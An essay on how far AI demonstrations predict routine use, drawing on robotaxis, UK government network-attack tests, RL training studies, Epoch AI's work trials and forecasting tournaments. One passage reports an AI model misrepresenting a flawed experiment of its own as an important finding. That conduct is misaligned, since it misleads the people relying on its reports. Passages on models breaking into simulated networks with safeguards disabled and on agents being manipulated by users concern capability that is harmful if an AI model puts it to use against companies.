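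Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, about twice as many as a year earlier. That makes driverless rides routine for people in those places, but they are still a tiny share of travel, given that Uber's customers worldwide take about 400,000 trips every 15 minutes.

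The delay depends heavily on which success counts as the first. As early as 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers controlled the accelerator and brakes.

| First success | Years until public driverless service (2020) | Years until 400,000 rides a week (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering across the US, 1995 | 25 | 31 |
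| Finishing the desert race, 2005 | 15 | 20 |
| Driverless ride in Austin, 2015 | 5 | 10 |

The closest match for a forecast about AI agents is the row where the first success left the same amount of work to do. An agent that completed a project in a simplified setting resembles the car in the desert, while one that worked for a real customer without help is closer to the car in Austin.

These delays also come only from the company that succeeded. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after a Cruise car had dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco and California had suspended the company's permits. All three programs had shown cars driving themselves on city streets. A forecaster in 2015 should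 therefore have given a much higher probability to some company running a driverless service by 2020 than to any particular company doing so.

In 2010, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) mentions that the bet came due in March 2026 and that Lee won. It took sixteen years, but a bet with a deadline does get settled, whereas Brin's supporters and critics can still argue about whether a ride with an employee behind the wheel counts.

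Part of the delay came from how long it takes to check that a car is safe. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a company whose cars had killed nobody would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than average. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about half that distance by September 2025. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate sooner, but doing so still takes millions of miles.

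### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models completed an attack on the hardest network the institute had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

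GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the ability was dependable on that network. The 23 successes are weaker evidence about other networks, because they all came from the same one.

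The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The public version might do much worse against a company with an alert security team. Even so, the institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

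The eight months span two different networks, so they aren't strictly the delay for one task. If anything, the figure understates the pace of progress, because the second network was harder. But the eight months end with dependable success in a test, whereas the delays for cars end with a public service. Cars were also slower to succeed dependably in tests. In DARPA's third race, held in 2007 through a mock town on a closed military base, only six of the 11 vehicles finished.

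### Why some delays are short

Progress in games has been similarly fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

A program can check whether an agent has won a game or broken into a simulated network. Attempts are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $50,000. Developers can run many copies at once and learn within a day whether a change has helped. A company testing cars, by contrast, has to buy the cars, drive them on real roads and wait for rare events.

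When a task can be checked automatically and with little effort, developers can also train a model on it. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. The resulting progress may be narrower than it appears. They add that maintainers of real software would reject many repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Failure in a simulation harms nobody, so developers can let an agent fail thousands of times while it learns. Some users can accept frequent failure too. A criminal who uses an agent to attack 100 companies may be satisfied if it breaks into ten of them, and won't wait for a regulator's approval. Harmful uses may therefore follow a first success much sooner than legitimate ones.

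Tasks that involve other people are harder to simulate, especially when those people want the agent to fail. Kapoor and colleagues describe a small shop in Anthropic's office that a Claude agent has run since June 2025. At first the agent lost nearly all its revenue because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week, but journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away.

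Some steps don't get faster when models improve. A robotaxi company needs permits, depots, insurance and cars for every new city, and it can lose its permit after one serious accident. An AI system that prescribes drugs or approves loans would need a regulator's consent and clear rules on who is liable for its mistakes. A forecaster should estimate these delays separately instead of assuming they will shrink along with METR's doubling time.

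### Does training turn rare successes into common ones?

After a first success, developers can often raise the success rate with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. This method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task in each round of training. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about 8% of the rounds will include a success. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, fewer than one round in 10,000 will, and the model will have almost nothing to learn from.

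Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested three small models on artificial tasks made up of several simple steps. Models that could do every step reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of training on examples of the combined steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. So a first complete success may matter more to a developer than good performance on all the separate steps.

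Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the idea on an agent that answers questions by searching documents. They measured pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with a limit of T interactions with the search tool per attempt. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. A small model got 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt, both before and after reinforcement learning on 200 other questions.

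The trained model solved 81 of the questions at least once, compared with 77 before training. But its success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, when a forecaster would have expected training to raise it.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training taught the agent to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but their evidence is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can easily happen by chance. The original model may have been able to solve some of the five, since a question with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can fail to raise the single-attempt rate, but it used one small model and few training questions, so it doesn't show that this usually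 happens.

Other results fit the usual account better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models to recall facts. The trained models clearly outperformed the originals when given up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The original models already knew many of the answers but rarely produced them, and training made those answers appear more often.

Training can sometimes raise a model's success rate above its pass@k before training. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@256 before training as the approximate ceiling on what training can achieve. *AuXSpec* (2026) is a clear exception. Its starting model, which writes formal descriptions of what a program should do, solved 85.7% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 88.2% within eight attempts and eventually 96.3%.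 The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model hadn't, and missed only one that the starting model had solved.

The other half of the caution is too strong, because pass@k does help predict results after training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared versions of a model from different stages of its early training and found that those with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also uses pass@k with many attempts to pick the version likely to do best after training. Pass@k can help a developer choose between starting points, but it doesn't let a forecaster convert a pass@256 of 80% into a success rate for next year's model.

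A first success is most likely to become common quickly if it occurs at least once in a few hundred attempts and a program can check it. A program can't check whether Apple would approve an app. Apple took ten days to review the breathing-exercise app, so a developer who wanted to train a model on thousands of submissions would first have to build a realistic simulation of Apple's review.

### Evidence that reliability lags

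Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that the reliability of AI agents grew slowly across all the leading developers. Their reliability score averages how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task, how well it copes with faults and reworded requests, and how well its stated confidence matches its results, so it isn't a success rate.

One part of the score, outcome consistency, can fall as an agent improves. For an agent that succeeds on a task with probability p, it equals (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent whose success rate rises from 0% to 50% does become less consistent, but that is little reason to prefer the older model. This measure makes up only one-ninth of the overall score, so it probably can't explain most of the lag.

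Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a customer's database the other 1% would still have a high average. The study tested models released up to early 2026 on two benchmarks, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own employees' work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks to models, which failed all of them. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

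In one small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a busy manager might have published it.

A score of 65% can overstate how close the models were to doing the job. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and the work must meet all of them. If the criteria are independent, an agent needs to meet each one 98.9% of the time to produce acceptable work 80% of the time. The criteria that models fail may also be the hardest ones.

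In November, Hong (2026) reported another round with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. One of them was GPT-6.2 Astra, which won all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest network. So a model can be dependable at a very difficult task with a clear goal and still need supervision in an office.

One task, making a basic chart, did become routine. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A forecaster who uses these tests to estimate delays should add the chart back, because a test that drops each task once models can do it will always seem unsolved.

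### A dated forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a company shows an agent completing a software project that would take a person 40 hours. A forecaster wants to know when agents will succeed on 80% of such projects.

The first step is to estimate today's success rate. METR's recent results suggest about 50% for the best models on tidy tasks of this length. OpenAI's figure of 46% on its own two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a much lower rate for everyday work. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.57 with each doubling of task length, as they do for GPT-5, that figure implies about 9% on 40-hour tasks. The forecaster can therefore try both 50% and 10%.

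When the time horizon doubles, a 40-hour task becomes about as hard for the new models as a 20-hour task was for the old ones, so the log-odds of success rise by 0.57. The number of doublings needed is:

doublings = (log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of today's rate) / slope

A rise from 50% to 80% takes (1.39 − 0) / 0.57, or about 2.4 doublings. A rise from 10%, where the log-odds are −2.20, to 80% takes (1.39 + 2.20) / 0.57, or about 6.3 doublings.

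GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the forecaster should also try a later pair of horizons. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, giving a flatter slope of 0.41. Estimates for newer models are much less certain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

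| Success rate today | Slope | Doublings to reach 80% | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57 | 2.4 | 9 months (September 2027) | 17 months (May 2028) |
| 10% | 0.57 | 6.3 | 23 months (November 2028) | 44 months (August 2030) |
| 50% | 0.41 | 3.4 | 12 months (December 2027) | 24 months (December 2028) |
| 10% | 0.41 | 8.8 | 32 months (August 2029) | 62 months (February 2032) |

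The starting rate matters most. Lowering it from 50% to 10% adds between 14 and 38 months, while changing the slope adds at most 18 months. Finding out how many attempts the company made and trying the agent on a few new projects would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the slope.

The faster doubling time deserves more weight for software. In April 2026 Lee calculated that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete week-long tasks in 2027. Models were completing tasks of that length by November 2026.

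These dates apply to a whole class of projects. The success rate on a single task can change much faster, because models tend to succeed at a given task nearly always or hardly ever. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the UK's hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run. If the manager needs an agent for one project, testing each new model on that project will be more informative than the table.

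A success rate of 80% may also be too low to count as routine. Going from 50% to 99% would take about 8 doublings at the steeper slope, or 29 to 56 months. Faulty tasks may make 99% unattainable. Lee notes that scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, stopped rising at around 93% because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Impossible requests would limit success on real projects in the same way.

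The last step is to add the time between a capable model and routine use. Companies need to run trials, change contracts, and decide who checks the work and who pays for mistakes. Three months would be quick, and two years wouldn't be surprising. Adding three months to the earliest date in the table gives December 2027, and adding two years to the latest gives February 2034. For a middle estimate, the forecaster could start from 10%, use the faster doubling time and add a year, which gives November 2029 to August 2030.

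A reasonable forecast for ordinary companies might then be a 10% chance that agents do such projects routinely by the end of 2027, 50% by early 2030, and 85% by early 2034. These probabilities are judgements, and the remaining 15% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. Projects with thorough automatic tests and harmless failures should become routine sooner, since models mastered the simulated networks in months. For work that needs a regulator's approval, the history of self-driving cars is a better guide.

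Better evidence should change the forecast. If the company chose 20 new projects in advance and its agent completed ten of them, the forecaster could start from 50% instead of 10%, and the middle estimate would move earlier, to late 2028.

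## How predictions based on demonstrations have turned out

People have been making predictions from AI demonstrations since the 1950s. Many of the deadlines have passed, so those predictions can be scored now, years before any forecast about 2030 can be.

A fair check needs forecasts written down in advance, because people easily misremember what they predicted. It also needs indisputable outcomes, which can be hard to get. In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how well its models could persuade people. A few months later OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so the question never got an answer.

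The choice of cases also matters, because listing only famous failures would make demonstrations seem meaningless, while listing only famous breakthroughs would make sceptics seem always wrong. Ideally, we would also know what the same forecasters expected before they saw the demonstration. Hardly any cases meet all these conditions. The AI Digest survey comes closest, because it happened to be open when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

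### The 1954 translation demonstration

On January 7, 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that machines might well be translating several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

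The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had picked 49 sentences that fit those limits. It would have translated those sentences correctly whether or not the method could work on newspaper text. The likelihood ratio between "this will scale up" and "this won't" was therefore close to 1, and the demonstration should hardly have changed forecasts about ordinary text.

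US government agencies funded another decade of research. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee the agencies had set up, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee printed newer systems' translations of ordinary scientific text and remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. The newer systems looked worse because nobody had chosen the text to suit them.

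Dostert was wrong by decades, but ALPAC was also wrong in 1966 when it saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. American funding collapsed after its report, yet the US Air Force was using a machine to translate Russian by the early 1970s, and Google put a free translator online in 2006.

The case shows how a forecast can fail. But people still tell the story because the prediction failed so badly, so it isn't a good guide to how often forecasts fail.

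### What OpenAI showed in December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, about four months before customers could use it. Three of its results got most of the attention.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best published score had been 2% when OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions, so outsiders had reason to want an independent test. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, later got at most about 18.7% when it tested o3 itself. An outsider who relied on OpenAI's announcement would therefore have overstated the score by about a third, but would have been right that it was far above the previous best.

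OpenAI reported a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where the previous best was 55%. The score was best-of-five, and the survey's organisers refused to count it. By May 2025 the best score from single attempts was 70%, so users could get nearly the same result within a few months of the announcement.

The third result came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. The 87.5% quoted in headlines was a best-of-many result, but o3 achieved most of that score with six samples. GPT-4o had scored only about 5%.

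ARC Prize tested o3 again after its release in April 2025, and it scored 53% at the medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released model wasn't the one it had shown in December. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the demonstration was shocking and the release was underwhelming by comparison.

### Forecasts before and after the announcement

AI Digest's survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 people. Most had heard of it through the organisers' own posts and newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their expectations of AI were therefore unusually high.

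According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. This makes the survey a natural experiment, because researchers can compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people and the organisers updated the survey's reference scores while it was open.

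One survey question was about the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025, which turned out to be 40.7%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, but doesn't give the medians. If these are percentage points, the medians were about 10% and 50%. A relative error of 30% would put the earlier median at about 28%, which can't be right because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24%, the figure they used in the survey, was already above that median.

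The demonstration made forecasts much more accurate. The group that forecast before it missed by about 30 points, and the group that forecast after it missed by about 10. Forecasters who had dismissed the announcement as marketing would still have missed by about 30.

The median forecast also rose too far, from 10% to about 50%, when the right figure was about 41%. Part of the excess may have come from the starting figure. The later group expected the record to climb about 26 points above o3's announced 24%. Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7%, and adding 26 points to that would have given a forecast of about 45% and cut the error roughly in half. Epoch AI's figure was the right baseline because the final 40.7% also came from its own tests, but nobody had that figure in January.

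The survey's overall median of 40% was very close to the actual result, partly because of lucky timing. The survey mixed answers that were far too low with a larger number that were somewhat too high. If it had opened on December 21, its median would probably have been about 50%.

The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the results made the same error on a larger scale. In May 2025 the researcher expected the score to pass 50% comfortably and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level, half were graduate level and a quarter were research level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems should have scored close to 75%. But the levels were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, and can fail on one that a student would find easier.

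### How the 2025 forecasts came out

The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column is the actual change divided by the forecast change, so 1 means the forecast was exactly right and 2 means the figure moved twice as far as forecast.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change / forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
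| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue × 12) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
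| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

The median SWE-bench forecast of 88% was too high, as a single model reached 80.9%. The o3 announcement may have contributed to the error. Some forecasters started from the 72% that OpenAI had reported and argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. The forecast was close to the 87% of problems solved by at least one of the many models that Epoch AI has run on the benchmark.

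The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Up to half of that error arose because the organisers told forecasters that the best score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some forecasters also expected AI companies to withhold high scores on a hacking test. Others called the benchmark hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising.

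OpenAI's announcement gave no o3 score for either Cybench or OSWorld, and both forecasts were too low. Perhaps people raised their expectations for the demonstrated tasks but not enough for others. This is only a suspicion, because the announcement gave no o3 score for RE-Bench either, and that forecast was almost exactly right. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

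Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey question was about annualised revenue, so the $30.4 billion is the monthly rate at the end of 2025 multiplied by 12, and the companies took in much less over the whole year. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about two-fifths of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, faster than even this enthusiastic group had expected.

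They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected the share of Americans who considered technology the country's most important problem to reach 2%, but it barely moved.

Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did, which is excellent. On revenue and public opinion, only about 65% did. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after publishing its analysis, so the 81% may be slightly out of date.)

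### The olympiad forecasts of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and progress in several technologies. Some were specialists in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. One question was what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

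AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and specialists 8.6%. In February 2022, OpenAI had shown a system that could prove two problems adapted from past olympiads. A forecaster who treated those proofs as an early sign, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, would have done better than one who considered them a curiosity.

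An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about one time in 43, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were careless. But they were also surprised on three AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
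| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the specialists, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the questions weren't independent. The same burst of progress in language models settled all four. Across all questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

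These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Making all their technology forecasts more optimistic would have improved the AI forecasts but made the carbon removal and hydrogen forecasts worse.

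The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

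AI benchmark scores change quickly. In the 2025 survey, a forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, and more accurate only on public opinion.

Published results seem to change minds that arguments alone don't. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's mind. By contrast, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose 40 points after the o3 announcement. The comparison is loose, since a test score can't settle a debate about human extinction.

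### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that to 24 because progress might have accelerated. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours.

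Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

By November METR's measurements had reached about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, and the year isn't quite over. But if 40 hours is about right, the January forecast, which she had abandoned as too cautious, was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess that replaced it was too high by a factor of at least 2.5.

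The most likely reason is that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, which was always very uncertain, was partly luck. Extending a steep trend from a lucky measurement carries the error into the forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5 and doubling every three and a half months, roughly the pace of 2025, would have given about 50 hours after a year, which is closer than either forecast.

The compiler and the game may also have misled her because they were so well specified. They were good evidence that agents could do more projects of that kind, but weaker evidence about the number she was trying to predict.

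Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of 2026, with no humans necessary. Colleagues told her this was a bit high, but in March she wrote that 10% seemed about right again, because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out.

### Greenblatt's revision and its reversal

Forecasters can also learn from a demonstration that doesn't happen. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought there was a good case for very fast progress that year, with models perhaps reaching time horizons of eight hours by the summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research,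 2025).

This was a reasonable way to use the evidence, because if an impressive result would have raised his forecast, its absence had to lower it. In a reply on the Redwood Research blog, he explained that the change in his forecast reflected the whole year's progress and that the release of GPT-5 only prompted him to write it up.

He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, they would have grown from GPT-5's level to between 16 and 24 hours by November 2026, depending on which of METR's two estimates for GPT-5 he started from. The measured horizon was about 40 hours, roughly twice as long.

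By spring 2026 he had reversed himself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, almost the same as at the start of 2025. (He gave 30% for a weaker milestone.) His odds had roughly halved on the evidence up to August 2025, then doubled again on the evidence of the following months.

Some of the new evidence came from demonstrations, including his own. He gave agents two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, along with an hour or two of written guidance. He judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up after themselves.

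He also said he had been wrong to expect horizons on software projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were about 20 times as long. He estimated that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's. If both estimates are right, an agent's horizon on an easily checked project is 40 to 60 times its horizon on everyday work at the same company. Developers naturally choose easily checked projects for demonstrations, so a forecaster who ignores this difference can make a very large mistake.

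Others changed their minds at about the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But he, Greenblatt and Cotra were all looking at METR's measurements of the same few models, so their changes of mind aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

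### Benchmark scores and real-world use

| What forecasters had seen | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer translating 49 chosen sentences, 1954 | Practical translation in three to five years | Still worse and dearer than human translators in 1966 | Much too optimistic |
| Systems that solved a few olympiad problems, 2022 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard reached in July 2025 | Too low |
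| A best FrontierMath score of 2%, late 2024 | About 10% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | 30 points too low |
| o3's reported 25% on FrontierMath, December 2024 | About 50% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | 10 points too high |
| No large jump in 2025 up to GPT-5 | Horizons doubling every 170 days, or 16 to 24 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours | Too low by about half |
| A five-hour horizon, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
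| A 12-hour horizon and several huge software projects, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too high by a factor of at least 2.5 |

Since 2022, the forecasts in this table that people made without a new, impressive result to react to have all been too low, and those they made just after one have been too high. Reacting to the result still brought the FrontierMath forecasts much closer to the truth, but it probably moved Cotra's time-horizon forecast further away. A forecast about three-quarters of the way from the old FrontierMath forecast to the new one would have been almost exactly right, but one benchmark is too little evidence to make that fraction a rule.

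Forecasts in the 2025 survey were closer for benchmarks than for real-world effects. The actual change on the benchmarks was between 0.8 and 1.7 times the expected one, while revenue changed 2.3 times as much as forecasters expected and public concern about a tenth as much. But scores on four of the five benchmarks can't go above 100%, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate them, and revenue has no such ceiling. Forecasters also had more good data on benchmarks. There were only two real-world questions of this kind, too few to tell whether people are generally worse at predicting real-world effects or the forecasters were unlucky on both.

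Real-world forecasts haven't all erred in the same direction either. Translation and self-driving cars took much longer than their promoters predicted, while AI revenue grew much faster than even enthusiasts predicted. A customer may pay $20 a month for a model that makes mistakes, but a robotaxi company can't operate until its cars almost never make them. Rapid revenue growth is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's finding that every piece of work it got from models needed revision or deserved rejection. To correct for past errors, a forecaster has to ask whether the forecast is about people buying an AI system or being able to leave it unsupervised.

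A good record on short-term forecasts doesn't show whose long-term view to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

Together, these cases give fewer than twenty outcomes, many of which depend on the same few models. By the usual statistical standards, we would need about 180 independent outcomes to tell whether events that a forecaster gives 70% happen 70% of the time rather than 60%. Forecasters could collect them faster by writing down one prediction before each major announcement and another the day after, about both the demonstrated task and a task that the developers didn't show.
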